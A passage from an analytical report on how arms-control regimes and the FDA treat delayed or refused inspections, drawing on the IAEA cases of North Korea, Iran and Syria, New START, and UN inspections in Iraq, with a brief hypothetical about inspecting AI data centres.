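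The CFE Treaty required a refusing state only to give assurance, while the British plan required it to show within ten days that it was complying. The British rule hardly needs a definition of delay, because a state that has not shown compliance by the tenth day has failed, however much it has argued, postponed or proposed alternatives. Renton's summary does not specify who would decide whether a demonstration was convincing, or whether failing to give one would itself be a violation. He called the duty a "stringent political obligation", which suggests that Britain was relying more on embarrassment than on a legal ruling. He did not mention anyone guarding the site, and ten days is twice the longest wait that the finished convention allows after the minimum notice.

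The test-ban treaty combines elements of both approaches. According to the US government's analysis, the inspected state has the final decision on access, but if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in other ways. On that reading, denying access breaches the treaty unless the state offers an alternative.

### A negotiated deadline: the 2015 Iran deal

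The nuclear deal that Iran made with six powers and the European Union in 2015 limited how long a dispute over access could last. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work somewhere, it first had to explain its concern to Iran and ask for clarification. If Iran's answer was unsatisfactory, the IAEA could request access in writing, and Iran could propose another way of settling the matter. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the date of that request to reach an arrangement. If they failed, the question went to the Joint Commission, whose eight members were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The commission had seven days to advise on what Iran must do, by consensus or by the votes of at least five members. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days.

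The threshold was five votes, so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. This was an unusual concession for the inspected side to make, and it addressed a question that the other treaties leave open, which is when a delay becomes unreasonable. Once the commission had voted, everyone knew what Iran had to do and by what date.

The access procedure did not state that missing the final date was a violation. A member that thought Iran had defaulted would have had to complain through the deal's separate dispute process, which could end with the return of UN sanctions. The whole process could also take longer than 24 days, because the clarification period came first and had no fixed length. Inspectors had no right under the procedure to seal or guard the site while the diplomats talked. Satellite images could show trucks and bulldozers, but not what people were doing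 indoors.

### The FDA's working definition

The best source for a detailed account of stalling is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects factories that make drugs and medical devices. Since 2012 American law has treated a drug as adulterated, whatever is in it, if the factory "delays, denies, or limits" an inspection or refuses to permit one. Congress told the FDA to explain what those words cover, and in 2017 extended the rule to devices. The FDA's current guidance, *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024), replaced a 2014 version. It does not bind courts, companies or the agency itself.

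Delay, denial, limiting and refusal overlap, and the FDA does not try to separate them. Delay covers postponing an inspection, slowing it once it has begun and producing records late. Denial is any behaviour that prevents an inspector from starting or finishing, including statements meant to mislead. Limiting means giving an inspector less access than the law requires, such as by closing off a room or blocking samples. Refusal includes passive behaviour, such as failing to unlock a door or not answering the phone while employees are plainly at work inside. In such cases, the test is whether the company's inaction kept the inspector out, regardless of motive.

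The agency sets many of its examples of bad conduct beside similar conduct that it might excuse:

| Situation | Unacceptable | Potentially reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a date | Asking to postpone an agreed visit without giving a good reason | Asking for another date because the plant makes drugs only once a month and would otherwise be idle |
| Plant not running | Agreeing to a date, then having operations shut down when the inspector arrives, without explanation | Being closed for scheduled maintenance when an unannounced inspector arrives |
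| Staff away | Blocking the inspection because certain people are absent, without explanation | Not having the right people at hand when an unannounced visit begins |
| Closed rooms | Keeping a working area shut until some later date, without explanation | Keeping the inspector out of a sterile area until he or she has put on protective clothing |
| Records | Handing over only some of the records, or blacking out parts the inspector may see | Needing time to translate records, gather a large volume or fetch them from storage elsewhere |
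| Photographs | Resisting photographs that the inspector considers necessary | Showing that photography would damage the product |

In other examples of misconduct, the companies offer no excuse. One company sends its staff home for the day and tells the inspector that it isn't making anything. Another falsely claims that it does not handle drugs, and a third deletes columns from a spreadsheet before giving the inspector a copy. A fourth leaves the inspector in a conference room, without documents or anyone to talk to, for so long that they cannot finish the inspection.

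Most acceptable excuses for delay are temporary. Putting on a gown takes a few minutes, a translator eventually finishes, and a plant that makes one batch a month will make another. Many of these excuses can also be checked. When a company has a good reason for providing records late, the FDA still expects it to agree with the agency on how long the delay will last. An excuse therefore justifies a particular length of delay for a particular task, and an open-ended excuse is suspect even if it is true.

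The guidance sets no general limit in hours. It relies throughout on the word "reasonable", which can cover bad-faith delays that a fixed deadline would allow. A state can use all 108 hours under the Chemical Weapons Convention in bad faith and still be on time, while a drug company that delays an inspector for an afternoon without a reason may already be in trouble. However, the agency whose inspector was kept waiting is the first to judge what is reasonable. Drug companies have to accept this, but a state is unlikely to accept it from a rival. That is a good reason for treaties to keep fixed deadlines and apply a standard of reasonableness only to what happens around them.

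### Judging an excuse

When a state has missed a deadline and has an explanation, four facts should decide whether to treat the delay as a refusal.

A delay should be judged first by how long it lasted compared with the time needed to remove the evidence. Three weeks can be harmless at one site and long enough to hide a violation at another. In 2003 Iran kept IAEA inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop for months and renovated it in the meantime, but the samples still showed traces of enriched uranium. An army can move tanks away overnight. Moving thousands of AI chips out of a data centre would probably take days and a visible line of trucks, but an operator could delete the records of a training run in minutes. A 24-hour limit, such as the one in the draft treaty on superintelligence, might therefore protect the hardware but not the records.

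An explanation should also count for less when it comes late. A state that reports a gas leak in the first hour commits itself before it knows what the inspectors have seen, and the inspectors can check with the fire brigade. If it first mentions the leak after three days of silence, it has had time to choose the story that fits best. The late explanation may still be true, since slow ministries or local commanders afraid of their superiors could also have held it up.

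An alternative to the requested access helps only if it would have exposed a violation. Inspectors who want to know whether a hall contains AI chips can learn something by measuring its power supply or looking in from the doorway, but not by touring the building next door. The offer also has to come before the evidence could have been removed, since wipe samples from a wall are much less useful after somebody has repainted it.

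The most important fact is whether anyone froze the site and watched it during the delay. If inspectors control the exits and nothing inside changes, a week's delay barely affects the inspection. In the earlier example, they would still catch 90 of the 100 violators, and a clean result would be as strong evidence of compliance as on the first day. A freeze also does little harm to a compliant state, because guards at the gate learn few of its secrets. It is fair to ask a state that needs more time to accept guards, and if it refuses them, its explanation for the delay becomes much less credible.

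Suppose an agreement gives governments 24 hours to open a suspected data centre to inspectors. Two governments each take 40 hours, and both blame an electrical fault. One reports the fault within two hours, lets inspectors seal the loading bays and gives them live readings from the power meters. The other says nothing until hour 30 and keeps the inspectors at their hotel. Both have broken the access duty. The first delay should be noted in the record and followed by an ordinary inspection. The second should count as a refusal even though the government eventually let the inspectors in, and if their search finds nothing, they should not certify the site based on that search alone.

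The four facts can conflict. A state may explain itself promptly and offer a sensible alternative, yet leave the site unwatched for longer than a clean-up would take. Even if the state is honest, the inspectors have lost the evidence they came for, so its explanation and offer should affect how severely the other parties respond, but not whether they treat the inspection as having taken place. Where an operator can destroy the evidence in minutes, even a guard sent promptly arrives too late, and the only remedy is to preserve the records before anyone announces an inspection.

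## Findings that inspectors cannot verify: North Korea and Iran

If a state keeps inspectors out for long enough, they may never be able to prove what it was doing. Under nuclear safeguards rules, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can still report the state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the Agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material was diverted to weapons. The Board does not have to find that diversion took place. It made the "not able to verify" finding about North Korea in 1993 and used the same wording about Iran in June 2026.

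### How a refusal reaches the Security Council

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Each signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, usually based on a standard model. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces North Korea's agreement.

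Article 73 of that agreement lets the Agency request a special inspection. The two sides must then consult, and under Article 77 inspectors need the state's agreement to enter places outside the usual ones. Article 18 prevents the state from using this requirement as a veto, or from keeping inspectors waiting while three arbitrators settle the dispute. If the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to grant access without delay, even if arbitration has begun.

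When a state still refuses, the Board can make two findings. One is non-compliance, under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty. Inspectors report the breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to the IAEA's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The other finding, under Article 19 of the safeguards agreement, is that the Agency cannot verify that nuclear material has not been diverted to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices.

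| | Non-compliance | Inability to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article XII.C of the Statute | Article 19 of the safeguards agreement |
| What the Board has to find | The state broke an obligation, for instance by refusing access | The Agency cannot confirm that no material went to weapons |
| Does it matter who is to blame? | Yes | No |
| Report to the Security Council | The Board "shall" make one | The Board "may" make one |

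An Article 19 finding is like the State Department's decision not to certify Russia's compliance with New START, but the finding is also grounds for international action.

Read literally, Article 19 could apply to any country, because inspectors can never prove that nothing is missing. The Board must therefore consider how much assurance earlier inspections have provided, and it must give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. These two requirements are the state's only protection against a hasty finding. The state can take most disputes with the Agency to binding arbitration, but Article 22 excludes disputes over an Article 19 finding. The Board does not presume that the state diverted anything, but in practice the state has to supply the missing evidence or accept the finding.

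### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it gave the Agency an Initial Report listing its nuclear material and installations, including a small amount of plutonium. North Korea said it had separated this plutonium in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at its Yongbyon nuclear centre. The work took place in an unfinished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

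Separating plutonium from used fuel, known as reprocessing, leaves radioactive waste. Plutonium and waste from the same operation should have matching isotopes, the variants of each element that build up while fuel is in a reactor. Inspectors sampled both, and by July 1992 the results contradicted North Korea's account. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, explained the mismatch in a Security Council briefing (IAEA, 1993). It indicated that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. Blix compared the plutonium and waste to two gloves that didn't match, which meant that there should be two more gloves somewhere. The samples also suggested several reprocessing operations, where North Korea had declared one.

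The analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. A few grams would have meant poor bookkeeping or an undeclared experiment, while several kilograms would have been enough for a bomb. The best way to find out was to look for the waste. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste.

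The Agency suspected two sites at Yongbyon. Its officials had visited one of them, a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory, in September 1992. The North Koreans said it had one storey, and the officials saw some military equipment inside but nothing nuclear. Satellite pictures taken during the building's construction later revealed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Its design strongly suggested a place for nuclear waste. The other site had the layout of a waste store and looked much like one the Agency knew near Baghdad. Pictures from the autumn of 1992 showed the North Koreans burying it under earth, removing the road to it and planting trees and shrubs.

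Officials visited another suspected site that September, became convinced that it had nothing to do with nuclear work, and dropped it from their inquiries.

### The request and the refusal

Blix first asked for an informal visit to the two sites, relying on an earlier North Korean invitation to visit any site. He thought this would be less dramatic than a special inspection, which the Agency had never carried out at an undeclared site. At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December, North Korean officials objected to sampling but did not refuse the visit. They refused it in later cables. Two more rounds of talks failed in January 1993, and on 9 February Blix formally requested a special inspection.

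North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and objected that the Agency was relying on another country's intelligence. Blix answered that the Agency had no interest in non-nuclear military matters, but that putting army equipment in a building did not exempt it from inspection. He added that the doubts came from the Agency's own samples, and that it could hardly ignore pictures that might explain them.

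On 25 February the Board looked at the pictures in a closed session. Without a vote, it declared access to the sites essential and urgent, the wording that triggers Article 18, and asked Blix to report back within a month. North Korea answered on 10 March that it could not consider admitting a team for now, because the United States and South Korea had resumed their joint military exercise, Team Spirit, and the country was in a "state of semi-war". On 12 March it announced it was leaving the NPT. Blix pointed out that withdrawal required three months' notice and that the safeguards agreement remained in force until then. Four days later the minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, wrote that his country could not receive inspectors.

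Blix then offered to discuss managed access, as long as inspectors could still do their work and take samples. Choi replied on 30 March that North Korea was always ready to consult, but that the special inspection was not open to discussion.

North Korea's withdrawal statement contains a better argument than the claim that the sites were non-nuclear. North Korea accused the United States, which it called a belligerent, of fabricating the intelligence to get North Korean bases opened one at a time. It predicted that if it refused, Washington would charge it with refusing a special inspection and seek sanctions at the Security Council. Coe and Vaynman's theory lends this argument some support, since North Korea was a weak country facing a strong enemy.

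But the details fit a violation better. North Korea had already let officials into the first building and shown them the military equipment there, so its refusal now served to keep inspectors out of the lower storey and prevent them from taking samples. The Agency asked to inspect only two sites and offered to limit what its inspectors saw. North Korea proposed more talks but no other way to test its account of the waste. The burial of the second site is harder to interpret, since armies also hide lawful installations from satellites. By far the best evidence was the mismatch in the samples, which the Agency had found before North Korea refused anything.

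### Two findings on 1 April 1993

The Board acted the day after North Korea's deadline expired. Its resolution (IAEA, *Report by the Director General on the implementation of the resolution*, 1993) found that North Korea was in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It separately found, under Article 19, that the Agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The Board reported both findings to the Security Council. According to The Independent, China and Libya voted against the resolution, and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained.

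The finding of non-compliance concerned North Korea's duty to give inspectors access. Blix had told the Board that North Korea was breaking its general obligation to cooperate, denying the special inspection and blocking the ordinary inspections meant to check its Initial Report. The Board could establish this from its correspondence with Pyongyang, without having to decide what was under the building.

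Blix kept the two questions apart for the rest of the year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Still Suspected of Making Nuclear Arms*, he told the General Assembly in November that the Agency "has not asserted" that North Korea was diverting material to weapons. But he could not clear North Korea either. His caution probably made it easier for governments to back him, since they could support inspections without accusing North Korea of making bombs. The Assembly voted 140 to 1 to urge North Korea to cooperate, with nine abstentions and only North Korea voting against.

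The Security Council's response was weaker. On 11 May it passed resolution 825, which called on North Korea to comply and asked Blix to keep talking to it. The vote was 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining (UN Security Council, 1993). The Independent reported that the sponsors had worded the text to avoid a Chinese veto. The resolution did not mention sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as a declaration of war.

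### What the finding achieved

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT on 11 June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. The safeguards agreement therefore survived, but inspectors could do less and less under it, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) describes. A team serviced the Agency's cameras and other equipment in May. Another arrived in August, after trouble over visas, and North Korea let it do only part of its work. When Agency officials went to Pyongyang in September, the North Koreans wanted the Agency to apologise, cancel its resolutions and hold the responsible staff to account before discussing anything else.

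By November, Blix believed that the cameras had run out of film and power. North Korea was willing to let inspectors replace them but not to accept the other inspections, and Blix refused to let it choose which safeguards to accept. The dispute had started with a question about plutonium from before 1992, but the Agency was now also losing its ability to check what was happening at the declared sites.

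The Agreed Framework, an October 1994 deal with the United States, froze North Korea's reactor and reprocessing plant but put off the special inspection for years. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Inspectors never took samples at the two sites.

The 2006 test showed that those who thought North Korea wanted a bomb were right. It does not show how much plutonium North Korea was hiding in 1993, or whether the two sites held the missing waste. The plutonium for the test could have come from fuel that North Korea removed from its reactor in 1994 and reprocessed after the deal collapsed. The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but nobody outside North Korea knows by how much. North Korea's refusal is therefore not a clear example of one that proved guilt, even though the country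 later built a bomb.

The finding brought the dispute before the Security Council without anyone having to prove a diversion, but it did not get inspectors into either site. The Council only asked North Korea to comply, and North Korea froze the reactor because of its agreement with the United States.

### Iran before and after the strikes

In Iran's case, by contrast, the non-compliance finding came before the Agency lost access to the main nuclear sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the resolution the Board passed a year later, recalls that finding and its date. Some accounts confuse the two resolutions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*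 (2026), for example, dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to bombed sites, but the Board made the finding before the sites were bombed.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. Davenport (2025) recounts in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Esfahan on the day Israel attacked. An Iranian law suspending inspectors' access took effect on 2 July, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2025). The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but to none of the bombed ones.

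The biggest gap in the Agency's knowledge concerns Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to the 90% or so that weapons usually require. Davenport judged that the stock had probably survived the strikes, along with some of the centrifuges that could enrich it further. Inspectors normally track such material by counting it regularly and using seals and cameras between visits. Once that record is broken, which the Agency calls a loss of continuity of knowledge, they have to find and measure the material again, and they have not been able to do so since June 2025.

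In September 2025 Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Two months later the Board passed the first of three resolutions that step by step brought Iran to the Security Council:

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Urged Iran to comply fully and account for its enriched uranium |
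| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Repeated that the Agency could not verify, and called access essential and urgent |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Told the director general to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council |

China, Niger and Russia voted against both the first and the last of these. Iran responded to the November resolution by formally ending the Cairo agreement. An Agency report written before the vote had already found that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement.

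The Board reported North Korea in the same resolution that found it non-compliant, but waited 15 months to report Iran. The Statute requires a report but sets no deadline, so a majority can delay the report for as long as it hopes for a deal. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, a September statement on behalf of France, Germany, Britain and the United States, Farrey (2026) told the Board that it had been patient in postponing a "mandatory action" and that Iran had wasted the extra time.

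Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis, and either can veto action by the Council. The Arms Control Association therefore thought the Council was unlikely to act. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and then passed a series of sanctions. Those sanctions had already returned in 2025 by a separate route, so the Council had little left to threaten Iran with after the new referral.

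### Whether access was impossible

Iran argues that the attacks made inspections impossible. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025), Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the Agency, said the attacks had created exceptional circumstances in which Iran could not legally or practically perform its verification duties as normal. In September 2026 he told the Board that giving inspectors safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Iran's state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) that Iran also thought it irrational to expect normal inspections while attacks continued.

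According to Farrey, the Agency has repeatedly replied that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevents its inspectors from entering, and that they could resume inspections at short notice. She conceded that safety concerns had affected the Agency's work in Iran.

This reply addresses the dangers of rubble and radiation better than the danger of further attacks. Najafi (2026), in *Statement of H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi before adoption of the resolution*, complained that the June 2025 attack came the day after the Board's vote. The timing does not prove that the vote caused the attack, but it gives Iran a reason to fear the process. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again. If inspectors recorded where the enriched uranium was, Iran might reasonably expect an enemy to learn the location and strike it. Iran would have just as good a reason to stay silent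 if it had diverted none of the uranium. Its refusal to account for the uranium is therefore weaker evidence of diversion than the same refusal would be in peacetime.

Still, "impossible" is too strong. Farrey told the Board that the Agency had no access to any declared facility between June and September 2026, which danger at the bombed sites does not explain. And on 24 September Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told Fox News that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which implies that it can provide access. Iran seems to be withholding access partly out of fear and partly because access is one of the few things it has left to bargain with.

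If access were impossible, Iran might not have broken its duty to give access to the bombed sites since the strikes. But that would not affect the June 2025 finding, which covers the years before the strikes. Nor would it affect the Article 19 finding, because the Agency cannot account for the uranium, whoever is to blame. In November 2026 Najafi said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). That argument is about fault, which Article 19 does not require.

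The referral had not restored access by late November. In October, Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported. On 13 November the Agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At the Board's meeting the following week, Grossi said the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) added that Iran still had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium.

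Another advantage of small steps is that Iran's answers would reveal more. A visit to an undamaged workshop, or a statement of how much uranium survived but not where it is, would be of little use to anyone planning an air raid, so fear of attack would be a much less convincing reason to refuse.

### Syria: a finding confirmed 15 years later

In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The IAEA began to investigate in 2008. Syria let inspectors visit the site once that year, after clearing away the ruins, and then refused their requests to return. In May 2011 the Agency concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024). The National (2026) reports that the IAEA's Board found Syria in non-compliance the same year.

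The 2011 finding about Syria went further than the 1993 finding about North Korea. In 1993 the Board found that North Korea was keeping inspectors out, but did not decide what was at the two sites. In 2011 the Agency reached a view on what the building in Syria was, and Syria's lack of cooperation did not guarantee that this view was correct.

The Agency was right that Syria had been secretly building a reactor at Dair Alzour. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in late 2024, the new government agreed in June 2025 to let the Agency examine four locations, according to *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (Kroepke, 2025). Inspectors excavated Dair Alzour. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Arms Control Association) reports that Grossi said the work "validates the long-standing evaluation" of a reactor built in secret. A confidential Agency report of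 September 2026 established that the Assad government had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities, including the unfinished reactor, according to *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Liechtenstein, 2026).

On 9 September 2026, the day it referred Iran, the Board voted unanimously to end the Syrian investigation. *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that delegates applauded. The origin of the nuclear material remains an open question, and Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, asked the Agency to keep the Board informed about it.

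Syria clearly had something to hide when it kept inspectors out, and the 2011 finding did not lead it to open the site. But this is only one case, and the world learned the answer only because the government fell. Governments that refused for innocent reasons and stayed in power have had no comparable chance to be cleared.

### New START: a finding with no agency behind it

In January 2023 the United States found that Russia had violated New START by refusing inspections. Like the Board's non-compliance finding on North Korea, this finding concerned only the duty to give inspectors access. It did not settle whether Russia had kept to the treaty's warhead limits.

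The New START finding differs from the IAEA's mainly in who made it. The treaty had only two parties and no inspectorate of its own, so the United States both accused Russia of a violation and judged whether one had occurred. Russia did not accept the judgment, and there was no board of other governments to confirm or reject it. But the United States could respond without anyone's permission. In the first half of 2023 it stopped sending Russia its own treaty data and notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. A finding by the IAEA's Board can carry far more authority, but the Board took 15 months to send one about Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes.

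The refusal also mattered less to the United States. It could still count Russian missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, which is largely why its doubts concerned a small number of warheads. Satellites help the IAEA much less in Iran, where the missing uranium would fit in a few vehicles and could be in any of thousands of buildings.

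## Putting the burden of proof on the inspected state: Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The IAEA's Board could act against North Korea and Iran because the Agency could not verify their claims. It did not have to prove what they had done. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council applied a stricter rule to Iraq, which had to prove that it had disarmed and would stay under economic sanctions until it did. Iraqi officials obstructed inspectors for most of the next seven years and then shut nearly all of them out for almost four more. Governments on every side of the dispute suspected that Iraq was hiding weapons. Iraq was concealing weapons programmes in the early 1990s, but it had no stockpiles left by the time the United States and Britain invaded in 2003.

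### The terms of resolution 687

On 3 April 1991 the Council adopted resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections, Iraq had to eliminate its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, under international supervision. The IAEA would check the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the rest. The sanctions imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait would remain until Iraq complied, and the Council would review them every 60 days.

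The Arms Control Association notes that the burden of proof was explicitly on Iraq. Iraq had to declare everything it had, and the inspectors had to check the declarations and report to the Council, but they did not have to find a weapon. If Iraq could not account for an item, that counted against it, even if nobody knew whether the item still existed.

There were good reasons for such a harsh rule. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own villages, and it had built a secret nuclear programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared reactors. Only Iraq knew how much it had made. In a lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist at the University of Oslo, compared the terms to those Germany had to accept after the First World War. She cited Thomas Pickering, then the American ambassador to the UN, who said that the resolution treated Iraq as a defeated state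 with no sovereign right to resist.

The reward for compliance was much vaguer than the duty to comply. Even after Iraq disarmed, the sanctions would continue until the Council agreed that it had done enough, and several Council members had just fought a war against Iraq. A permanent member's veto usually protects the accused state, as Russia's and China's may protect Iran, but here it allowed the United States to keep the sanctions in place by itself.

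### The cover-up of 1991

Iraq's senior weapons scientists advised the government to disclose its weapons programmes fully. They argued that nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees from inspectors who could go anywhere. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran the programmes, overruled them. According to Braut-Hegghammer, he considered options from full cooperation to none and decided to declare only what he thought the outside world already knew. Iraq would admit to chemical weapons and missiles, which it had used in war, and hide what it could of the nuclear and biological programmes. Iraqi intelligence officers complained in memos that they could not keep up the pretence for months. At some sites, staff were still trucking documents out the back as the inspectors arrived.

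In mid-1991 an inspection team led by the American David Kay caught the Iraqis moving equipment out of a base. The team photographed a convoy of 85 trucks leaving with large pieces that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme.

That summer Iraq also secretly destroyed its banned weapons and soon afterwards disbanded the programmes, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer. Destroying the weapons without supervision broke resolution 687 and removed the best proof that Iraq had obeyed the resolution's main demand. In 1992 Iraq admitted that it had owned more missiles and chemical weapons than it had declared, but it could offer little more than its word that most of them were gone. UNSCOM was still asking about thousands of chemical warheads in 1998.

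Braut-Hegghammer recounts that after his capture, Saddam Hussein told American interrogators that Iraq had been wrong to destroy weapons without the UN watching. When they asked whether Iraq had also been wrong not to disclose everything, he said it was a very good question but never answered it.

### Blocked inspections and the Council's responses

The Arms Control Association lists a long series of confrontations, of which these were among the most important:

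| Date | What Iraq did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1991 | Moved banned items away from sites and denied access to others | The Council passed resolution 707, which declared a material breach and demanded unrestricted access |
| September 1991 | Took documents back from inspectors, which led to a four-day standoff | The Council threatened military action, and Iraq returned the documents |
| July 1992 | Kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture for three weeks | The United States threatened force but the Council did not. A deal let in a team without American, British or French members |
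| January 1993 | Barred UNSCOM's aircraft | The Council declared a material breach and warned of "serious consequences". Iraq gave way after American-led air strikes |
| March to June 1996 | Delayed visits to five sites, then refused access to others | The Council passed resolution 1060, with no threat of force. Iraq blocked another inspection the next day |
| June 1997 | Blocked several sites and grabbed at the controls of UNSCOM helicopters in flight | The Council passed resolution 1115, which suspended the 60-day reviews of sanctions |
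| September to November 1997 | Closed "presidential sites", then ordered American inspectors out | The Council passed resolution 1134, but China, France, Russia and two others abstained. Russia negotiated the inspectors' return |
| January to February 1998 | Kept eight presidential sites closed | Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, agreed special procedures with Iraq, and inspectors visited the sites that spring |
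| August to October 1998 | Stopped inspections, then monitoring as well | The Council condemned both steps. In between it offered a full review of Iraq's progress if inspections resumed |

On 16 December 1998 UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their staff. A few hours later the United States and Britain began three days of air strikes, and Iraq declared that inspections were over.

The Council could easily condemn each breach of the access duty, but condemnation alone gave Iraq little reason to comply. Iraq gave way in 1991 and 1993 when it faced military force, but it ignored resolution 1060 within a day of its adoption. By 1997 it could also see that the Council was divided.

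The refusals varied a great deal in how strongly they indicated hidden weapons. The convoy in 1991 was carrying nuclear equipment. Inspectors visited the presidential sites in 1998 without incident, but Iraq had had months to clear them, so the visits did little to show that the sites had never held anything prohibited.

The events of 1995 did more than any blocked inspection to convince people that Iraqi obstruction meant hidden weapons. After four years of denials, and faced with the inspectors' evidence, Iraq admitted on 1 July that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, though it denied having made any weapons. On 8 August Hussein Kamel defected. Iraqi officials then took inspectors to his farm, showed them hundreds of thousands of pages of documents and blamed him for hiding them. The inspectors learned that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons, and that in 1990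 it had begun a crash effort to build a nuclear weapon within a year. In November they also uncovered an ongoing covert operation to buy banned missile gyroscopes.

After that, every new admission made Iraq look worse. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), a blog post about Gudrun Harrer's history of the nuclear inspections, quotes her argument that Iraq really did try to tell the full truth between 1996 and 1998. By then Iraq had spent years admitting only what inspectors would have discovered anyway, so few people believed it. If it had disclosed even one machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten, they would have asked what else it had left out. The Iraqi nuclear physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar recalled that "one cover-up led to another, and another".

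### Resolution 1441 and the word "and"

In September 2002, with the United States threatening war, Iraq agreed to let inspectors return. They would come from the IAEA and UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), headed by Hans Blix. On 8 November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1441* (2002), which set new rules for the inspectors.

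Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted in 2002, found Iraq already in material breach and gave it a "final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete declaration of its weapons programmes and had to give inspectors immediate access to any place, record or person they chose. Inspectors could also stop all movement in and around a site to keep evidence from disappearing during a delay.

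In paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441, the Security Council tried to settle in advance what obstruction would mean. It decided that "false statements or omissions" in Iraq's declarations "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply" and cooperate fully would be a "further material breach", to be reported to the Council for "assessment" under paragraphs 11 and 12. Those paragraphs required the heads of the inspectorates to report any interference at once and the Council to meet when it received a report. In paragraph 13, the Council recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences".

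Paragraph 4 was attractive because nobody would have to argue afterwards about whether a refusal of access was serious, or guess what inspectors would have found. But its wording caused trouble almost immediately because the "and", read strictly, meant that Iraq would commit a further breach only if it both lied in its declaration and failed to cooperate.

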